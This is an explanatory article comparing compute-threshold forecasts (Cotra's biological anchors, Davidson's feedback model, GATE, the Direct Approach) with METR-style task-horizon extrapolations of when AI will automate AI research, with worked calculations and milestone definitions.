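# Forecasting the automation of AI research: task-horizon models and compute-threshold models compared

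## What are the two ways of forecasting when AI will automate AI research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable. Researchers write and debug code, choose which experiments get scarce computer time, run them and interpret the results. AI systems already do part of this work at the companies that build them, and several groups of forecasters have tried to estimate when AI will do all of it.

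The date when AI automates AI research matters because of a possible feedback loop. An AI that can do AI R&D can help build its successor, which may do the work better, and progress could become much faster than human researchers manage alone. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, gave this as his reason for forecasting research automation before anything else. He added that diminishing returns to research would work against this speedup, and that he was very unsure how the two effects would balance.

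Most quantitative forecasts use one of two kinds of model. With a compute-threshold model, the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI with the required ability, and then when developers will have that much. Task-horizon models are based on the performance of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. The forecaster uses measurements of how long a task agents can complete and extends the trend until the tasks are long enough to represent the job of a human coder or researcher.

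### A ladder of milestones

"Automating AI research" can mean several things that might happen years apart, and a forecast can depend more on the definition than on the method. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

The first in the AI Futures Project's series of milestones concerns only coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition, in which an AI placed in a present-day AI company and given 5% of the company's computing power must get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without AI help.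 A team of humans and AI might still do better than either alone, so a company could reach this milestone and have good reasons to keep its engineers.

Besides coding, research requires setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, a skill that forecasters call research taste. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a company with a SAR as one that would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. AI R&D is then fully automated. After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a working test, the group asks whether the AI could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months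 to prepare. The last milestone is superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything.

The order of the stages is a reasonable assumption. Coding comes first partly because the best measurements are of coding, and the forecasters separately estimate how long it will take to get from automating coding to automating the rest. Progress may not follow this order. One reader of the 2025 model suggested that coding and research taste could be two ends of a single spectrum running from small tasks to large ones. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, who works on the model, pointed to preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

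In November 2026 no company had publicly reached even the first rung, but AI help had become substantial. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had four researchers spend eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the researchers found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

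### Training compute and effective compute

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Forecasters measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Because the totals are enormous, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 10^27 FLOP is two OOMs more than 10^25.

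Raw arithmetic misses half the story, since researchers keep finding cheaper ways to get the same result. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If a developer can match with 10^25 FLOP a model that took 10^26 FLOP two years earlier, algorithmic progress over those two years was a factor of ten. Effective compute puts the two together:

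effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms since a reference year

A training run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the reference year counts as 10^27 effective FLOP. Because the two factors multiply, if training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year.

A developer can directly count only the first factor, so a good part of effective compute is a judgement about performance. To get the second factor, someone has to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to produce the new model, and usually nobody has trained that model the old way. The estimate also requires a way to measure whether two models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project made this point in August 2026 when it explained why its website had begun to show a benchmark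 index by default instead of effective compute. It added that the idea of a single number for training compute that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other quantity, the time horizon. The researchers, most of them at METR, had skilled people do a set of software and research tasks and used the time each task took as its length. They then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so a curve fitted to an agent's results shows its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

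The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor of four to six in Kwa and colleagues' data. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour. Both grew at almost the same pace, with doubling times (the calendar time in which the horizon doubles) of 207 days and 204 days, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length a roughly fixed time after the 50% horizon does. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts this delay at fourteen months, or two doublings; with a sixfold gap it would be closer to eighteen months. A forecaster who thinks an AI must be reliable to replace human coders will therefore pick a later date from the same chart.

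A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long a human would need, not by how long the AI runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human is a new hire or freelancer who lacks an experienced employee's background. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

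### The formula that both methods share

Both methods take a quantity that grows, pick a level of it that marks the capability, and work out when the quantity will get there. If it grows by a constant factor each year, the arithmetic is short:

years = log(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The base of the logarithm does not matter as long as it is the same above and below.

The first way extrapolates effective compute. If, for illustration, today's best model was trained with 10^27 effective FLOP, an AI able to automate research needs 10^33, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then the gap is six orders of magnitude (OOMs). Developers would close one OOM a year, so the AI would arrive in six years.

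Suppose that the best agents have a time horizon of one hour, that replacing human coders requires a horizon of 1,024 hours (about six months of full-time work), and that the horizon doubles every six months. Going from 1 to 1,024 hours takes ten doublings, or five years. In the formula, two doublings a year give a growth factor of four, and log 1,024 ÷ log 4 is 5.

Both forecasts depend on the logarithm of the threshold and the present level, which reduces the effect of errors in those two inputs. A threshold ten times too low makes the compute forecast one year too early and the horizon forecast about twenty months too early. An error in the growth rate scales the whole forecast, because the logarithm is divided by that rate. If effective compute grows threefold a year instead of tenfold, the same six OOMs take about twelve and a half years instead of six. If the horizon doubles every four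 months instead of six, ten doublings take three years and four months instead of five years.

Real forecasts don't assume constant growth. Spending on chips and staff cannot keep rising at recent rates forever, which would slow the horizon's growth, while AI help with research would speed it up. The horizon's growth might also be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time or less effective compute than the one before. If the first doubling in the toy case takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 1,024 hours, or about six working months, after about three years and three months. Steady doubling would take five years to get there. By then the superexponential horizon would be infinite, because the shrinking doubling times add up to only five years, even over infinitely many doublings.

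### What each method measures and what it guesses

A compute-threshold forecaster can estimate the present level of compute from the size of recent training runs, subject to the difficulty with algorithms already mentioned, and can estimate growth from past trends in spending, hardware and efficiency. Nobody has trained an AI that automates research, so the forecaster has to estimate the threshold by comparison, most often with the human brain.

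A task-horizon forecaster has the advantage of measuring the current horizon and its growth rate from tests of actual agents, but the threshold is a guess here too. Nobody has seen an AI replace a company's coding staff, so nobody knows what horizon it would need (its horizon requirement). In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take a 100-year horizon. Those lengths differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings, which would take about five years at the illustrative rate of two doublings a year. By August 2026, his group said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

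### The forecasters and what they dispute

Ajeya Cotra gave the compute-threshold method its best-known form in 2020 with biological anchors, which set the threshold by comparison with brains, lifetimes and evolution. Tom Davidson built on it with a model in which AI automates research step by step, which brings the threshold closer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later published a similar model called GATE. For the task-horizon method, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their colleagues at METR produced the measurements and a first simple extrapolation. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then built the AI Futures Model around those measurements, but they extrapolate the horizon as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time, so their work draws on both methods. The two groups of researchers also overlap, since Cotra now works at METR (Mother Jones, *The AI safety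 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

It is hard to tell whether the two methods give the same date. Cotra's report had a median of 2050, while Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The later forecast could draw on six more years of evidence, and Cotra was forecasting a different milestone, an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

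The two methods also differ in how their forecasts change when a better agent appears. A better agent raises the measured horizon, which changes the task-horizon forecast. A compute-threshold model doesn't use that measurement directly, so its date shifts only if the forecaster decides that algorithms have improved faster than assumed or that the threshold is lower. Whether this is a weakness of compute-threshold models depends on how well the benchmarks reflect real work. Ramez Naam, a critic of the horizon forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

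A forecast is prior-dominated if the forecaster's priors, the beliefs held before looking at the data, determine the result so strongly that different data would barely change it. Critics can say this of a forecast that uses a compute threshold based on the human brain, but it seems not to apply to a trend fitted to test results. We can check by changing the data that go into each model, keeping the assumptions fixed, and seeing how far the forecast date moves.

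## How does a compute-threshold model arrive at a date?

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), her term for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where she worked at the time, released the report as a work in progress, not as its own view. Cotra split the forecast into two questions. How much compute would it take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms? And in what year could a developer afford that much?

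Holding algorithms at their 2020 level separates the two questions. Cotra estimated how much compute researchers in 2020 would need if they had an enormous budget and a few years to experiment. Later algorithmic progress lowers that requirement, which brings the date forward as much as an equivalent increase in the compute a developer can buy.

### Six ways to count the computation behind a brain

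Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated the computation needed to produce something like it. The estimate depends on what counts as the brain's "training", so Cotra gave six answers, called anchors, each with its own probability distribution over training compute. Some summaries count four because three of the anchors use the same biological comparison and differ in a single input.

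The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain does between birth and peak productivity. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP every second. A person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which makes 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need much more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

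For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. She guessed that about 10^21 ancestral creatures were alive at a typical moment, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, doing about 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. She thought engineers could probably do better than evolution, because its populations were needlessly large and its selection signal was noisy. She did not lower the figure, partly to make up for computation she might have missed.

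The three neural-network anchors start from the size of a brain instead of its history. Cotra assumed a model that does about as much computing as a brain, and used trends in machine learning to estimate what training it would cost:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words of text, for example). H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much subjective time the model must work through before its trainers can tell whether a small change to it helped. H differs from the time horizon that METR measures. P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. K is a constant, and K × P^0.8 is the number of attempts the model needs.

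Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse, with 3 × 10^9 parameters, an F of 10^11 and a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 attempts. Each attempt takes 3,600 × 10^11 FLOP, so training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. She argued that it was unsurprising, at that price, that nobody had done it.

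For a transformative model she centred F on 10^16, ten times the brain's rate, to allow for a less efficient design. She centred P on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the brain's number of synapses. H was her largest source of uncertainty, so she split it into short, medium and long ranges and made each one an anchor. The median requirement rises from 10^31 FLOP for the short range to 10^38 for the long range, so this one unmeasured input moves the threshold by seven OOMs by itself.

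The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years, but sets the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and that AI researchers might do the same.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
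| Short-horizon neural network | Training a brain-scale network, about 32 seconds per attempt | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with brain-scale computation and genome-scale parameters | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Training a brain-scale network, about nine hours per attempt | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Training a brain-scale network, about a year per attempt | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
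| Evolution | All nervous-system computation since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of the six | More than the evolution anchor allows | No estimate | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor gives roughly the right requirement. She wrote that they depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person", but she also used some evidence. She reasoned that if a few million dollars' worth of compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out every requirement below 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft, and reduced the probability of anything between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 and contributed to its low weight. Similar reasoning counted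 against the genome anchor, which implied that a model able to pick up new video games should cost only a little over $2 million to train, when no such model existed.

The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. Cotra thought 25% was defensible here but did not see how anyone could justify 50%. By her estimate, AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft well with less compute than all the nervous systems in evolutionary history used in one second. In the dating step, she assumed that if all six anchors are too low, transformative AI does not arrive this century, so the model cannot give more than a 90% chance of it by 2100.

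### From a requirement to a year

The second half of the forecast projects three trends, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The projection starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

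A rough calculation with these inputs converts an anchor into a date. Spending that doubles every two years adds 0.15 OOMs a year, and a price that halves every 2.5 years adds 0.12. If algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the total is about 0.39 OOMs a year. The medium-horizon median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is 7.9 OOMs above what a developer could buy in 2025. Algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025 closes 0.6 OOMs of that gap, and the remaining 7.3 take about nineteen years, until roughly 2044. The same arithmetic gives about 2035 for the short-horizon median. By the early 2040s spending has reached its ceiling and grows only as fast as the economy, so developers gain 0.25 OOMs a year. Each further OOM then takes four years instead of two and a half, which puts the evolution anchor around 2070, or later if algorithms stop improving.

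Cotra combined the anchors into one forecast instead of choosing among these dates. For each year she worked out how much compute a developer could afford and what share of each anchor's distribution lay below that amount. She multiplied each share by the anchor's weight and added the results. Suppose that in some year the affordable compute covers 95% of the lifetime distribution, 90% of the short-horizon one, 70% of the genome one, 50% of the medium-horizon one, 10% of the long-horizon one and 5% of the evolution one. The weighted sum is about 47%, which is the model's probability that developers can afford to train transformative AI by then. Repeating this for every year from 2025 to 2100 gives the full forecast.

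According to Epoch AI, the model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% with the conservative inputs, 45% with the aggressive ones and 18% with her best guesses. Her own rounded figure for 2036 was 15%.

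### A bound or a prediction?

Cotra expected the model to overstate the chances in the near term, when obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and to understate them in the long term, because researchers would by then have found approaches other than scaling up 2020 methods. Still, Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model's output had been close to her overall view at the time, because other ways of looking at the question had not moved her far from it.

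Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought the method was better suited to "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. Cotra estimated the cost of a brute-force approach, in which a developer trains one brain-scale model by trial and error on the hardest tasks that people do. Any cheaper route would bring the date forward, and Karnofsky lists several in *Forecasting transformative AI*, including much more efficient training, explicit programming of some abilities and combinations of many specialised systems. He adds that weaker AI might earn enough money, or help researchers enough, to make the large training run affordable early. The year in which brute force becomes affordable is therefore a kind of latest plausible date.

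The bound is soft, because compute might not be the only obstacle. Karnofsky points out that developers also have to give the model a huge number of tries at tasks such as original science during training, which could prove prohibitively hard. He still judged the report more likely to be too cautious than too bold, and he relied on it mainly for the broad conclusion that developers would probably reach even some of its more extreme compute levels this century. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that much of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions about how transformative AI would be built that Cotra had explicitly not made.

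The model's date is easier to defend as an upper bound than as a median, because an upper bound still holds if the event comes earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises the report for foreseeing the gains from scale but calls its 2050s date no longer plausible, and others have since re-run the model with corrected inputs. But an upper bound in the 2050s is of little use if forecasters are now debating between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

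### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the date until a developer reaches the threshold. Tom Davidson's 2023 framework, which Open Philanthropy published, includes the research help that AI gives before then. Its end point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements and used 10^36 effective FLOP, measured against 2020 algorithms, as his best guess for AGI. He added a lower threshold of 10^32 effective FLOP for AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He calls the four orders of magnitude between the thresholds the effective FLOP gap. Across this gap, the share of tasks AI can perform rises with effective compute.

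The evidence for the size of the gap is thin, as Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy acknowledges. GPT-3 had about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five OOMs. A comparison with brain size gives a smaller estimate. In humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. If that relation held much further out, which Davidson calls a heroic extrapolation, a tenfold larger brain would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need a hundred times more training compute, so the gap would be about two OOMs. He settled on four and considered anything from one to eight plausible. The gap also depends on how much compute AGI requires. If AGI needed only 10^30 effective FLOP, and the largest training run so far (3 × 10^24) fell short of automating 20%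 of tasks, the gap would have to be less than 5.5 OOMs.

Developers cross the gap by increasing the effective compute of their largest training run, which Davidson writes as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. He estimated that with human investment alone, effective compute would at first grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year, because developers could devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. Once that share stopped rising, growth would fall to about 0.4 OOMs a year. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, a gap of four OOMs takes eight years to close.

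AI speeds up progress during the crossing by automating part of the research. If AI does half of the tasks in a research programme, the human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles their output. If there are many copies of the AI, they can also do their half much more thoroughly, which raises output further until the tasks that still need people limit it. In Davidson's model, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and, with his best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, by at most 1/(1 − x)^3. The multiplier is between 1.25 and about 2 when 20% of tasks are automated, between 2 and 8 at half, and between 4 and 64 at three quarters.

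Extra research then increases effective compute. Davidson fitted past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had gone with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Each doubling for software research had gone with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though the data were much weaker. Automation also enlarges the economy, which makes more money available for training. At each step of the simulation, effective compute sets the share of tasks that AI performs, and that share sets the pace of research and economic growth. These in turn determine effective compute at the next step. The loop is slowed by hardware research's need for physical equipment and software research's need for computer time to run experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that even unlimited AI researchers could speed up hardware research only about a hundredfold without more equipment.

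A fuller model of human investment, with delays and bottlenecks that the eight-year calculation ignored, gave a crossing time of about twelve years. Adding the feedback from AI automation cut this to about five. Davidson then ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from his ranges of uncertainty, and the median fell to about three years. This was partly because runs with a low AGI requirement cannot have a large gap, which brought the typical gap down to 3.3 OOMs, and partly because some runs made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. One run in ten took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5.

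The three-year median is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adopt the AI within a year if they made it a priority. The median is 4.3 years for the same range of tasks in hardware and software research alone. This period starts earlier because AI may already have taken over a good part of research by the time it could automate a fifth of the economy's tasks.

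Davidson's median year for AGI was 2043, against 2053 for Cotra's model with the same training requirements. He attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI that had not yet reached AGI, and about two to faster growth in spending. He described his probabilities as "massively in flux" and widened the range beyond the simulation's, giving a one-in-ten chance that the crossing takes more than twenty years. The framework also assumes that enough compute would have produced AGI with the ideas of 2020, and it leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting new AI to use. If that assumption is wrong or either omission matters, the three-year estimate could be much too short, and the simulation would not show the error.

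### GATE and the Direct Approach

Epoch's GATE model, released in 2025, also uses a threshold of effective compute to mark full automation, and the share of tasks that AI can do rises as the largest training run approaches it. GATE differs mainly in how it models spending. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending by judging how willing people would be to invest. In GATE, a simulated decision-maker divides the economy's output between consumption now and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital, to get the most value from consumption over time. If the expected returns from automation are large enough, investment can jump years before AI reaches the threshold. Real investors face uncertainty and cannot coordinate like a single planner, so the spending path is better read as the investment that would be worthwhile if the model's assumptions were true. Epoch presented GATE as a way to explore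 how automation might unfold and cautioned against reading its dates as precise predictions. The threshold is still an input that GATE cannot estimate independently.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch, tried in 2023 to derive the threshold from the behaviour of language models, without any comparison to brains. They called their method the Direct Approach. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its average error is called its loss, and scaling laws describe how the loss falls as training compute grows. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The excess over this minimum measures how far the model's text differs from human text.

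This excess also determines how long a passage must be before a reader can tell the model's writing from a human's. If the model's excess loss is ε per token (in natural-log units), each token gives an ideal judge, on average, ε units of evidence about who wrote the passage. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6 units, which takes about 4.6/ε tokens. With an excess of 0.01, that is about 460 tokens, or roughly a page. Human judges are less sensitive and need more text, so Barnett and Besiroglu included an adjustment for this.

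To set a threshold, the forecaster picks a text length that represents a valuable job, such as the length of a scientific paper, calculates the excess loss at which a model's passage of that length would pass as human, and uses a scaling law to find the training compute needed to reach that loss. The argument is that if nobody can distinguish the model's papers from those of competent scientists, the model can do the part of the scientists' work that goes into writing them. The threshold rises steeply with length. Doubling the length halves the allowable excess loss, which takes roughly ninety times as much training compute, or almost two orders of magnitude, under the scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022.

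Barnett and Besiroglu offered the result as an upper bound. A model might do research well long before its writing became statistically indistinguishable from a scientist's, since many of the differences a perfect judge could detect have nothing to do with the quality of the work. A forecaster using the Direct Approach has to choose what length of text represents the job and how far beyond the tested range to trust the scaling law, instead of choosing a biological anchor.

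## How does a task-horizon model arrive at a date?

Like the Direct Approach, a task-horizon model needs a length that represents the job, but the forecaster measures it in hours of human work instead of words. METR has estimated time horizons in the same unit for models going back to 2019. The forecaster extends the trend in these estimates to the chosen length, then corrects for what a straight line leaves out.

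### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. The shortest are single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

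To measure task length, the researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person completes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the use of human time as an external scale as the key idea of the method.

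Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, though METR now makes six attempts. Some tasks produce a score instead of a pass or fail, and for these the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. On the eight-hour research tasks, for example, an agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results, which gives its chance of success on a task of length t:

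chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = e^x ÷ (1 + e^x)

The values of h and β are those that best match the agent's record. When the task length t equals h, ln h − ln t is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when β × (ln h − ln t) equals ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). For example, an agent with an h of two hours and a β of 0.86 has a 77% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

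### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. On such a plot, steady doubling appears as a straight line. The horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025, which is between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. It accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.98), according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which disputes that the growth is exponential.

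The researchers trusted the growth rate more than any single horizon. If their tasks happened to be unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would change much less.

The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It then compared the trends on the two suites:

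| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon has grown faster in recent years on both suites. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, though the AI models had not changed. The top row is nearly the same in both columns, partly because METR kept the old measurements for models released before 2023.

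Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months. Daniel Kokotajlo used that figure in December 2025 for the period since 2024, and the AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026 gave 4 to 4.5 months. METR's January figures predate its March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake.

Kwa and colleagues suggested that the recent speedup came from a new kind of training, in which developers reward a model for completing whole tasks. They thought more of this training would probably keep growth above the old rate, but that the speedup could also be a one-time gain. Kokotajlo leaned towards the one-time gain, arguing that companies had increased this training very quickly from a small base and could not keep doing so once it used most of their training compute. He therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average.

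### Extending the line

The simplest forecast assumes that one of these doubling times will continue. The most capable model in METR's January table was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.33 hours. Newer models have longer horizons, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A work-month is about 167 hours. Dividing by 5.33 gives 31.3, which is 4.97 doublings. A work-year is 2,000 hours, which is 375 times the starting horizon, or 8.55 doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the dates:

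| Doubling time | 50% horizon of one work-month | 50% horizon of one work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days | 2.7 years, mid-2028 | 4.6 years, mid-2030 |
| 131 days | 1.8 years, September 2027 | 3.1 years, December 2028 |
| 89 days | 1.2 years, February 2027 | 2.1 years, December 2027 |

If the horizon at 80% success is a fifth as long, requiring 80% success instead adds about 2.3 doublings. Those doublings take about 15 months at the slowest rate in the table and about seven months at the fastest.

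Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation in March 2025 and got a central date of mid-2029 for the one-month horizon. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be productive after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as a new hire does. Their 80% interval was about two years wide, but it accounted only for noise in the data. They attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the difference between test tasks and actual work.

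The trend could change if its causes do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) notes that computing power grew exponentially over the same years as the horizon. If horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth, then under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, a one-month horizon at 80% success comes seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

### The AI 2027 model

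*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), by the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder by keeping METR's trend and adding terms for some factors that could change it. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder that the team uses now.

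The "time horizon extension" model starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. They disagreed about how long the horizon needed to be. Lifland's median estimate was ten work-years, or 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings away. Jurkovic's was a month and a half of work, about ten doublings away. With steady doubling, the horizon reaches Lifland's requirement in 73 months and Jurkovic's in 45.

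Steady growth was only one of the possibilities they simulated. Lifland gave it a 45% probability, with another 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on growth that slows down. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total time for n doublings is a geometric series:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

Under superexponential growth, Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 37 months and Jurkovic's ten take 29. The two required time horizons differ by a factor of about 80, which adds 28 months under steady growth but only eight under superexponential growth.

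Lifland and Jurkovic then made two smaller adjustments. They added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough to count as superhuman, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are stronger than the ones they release.

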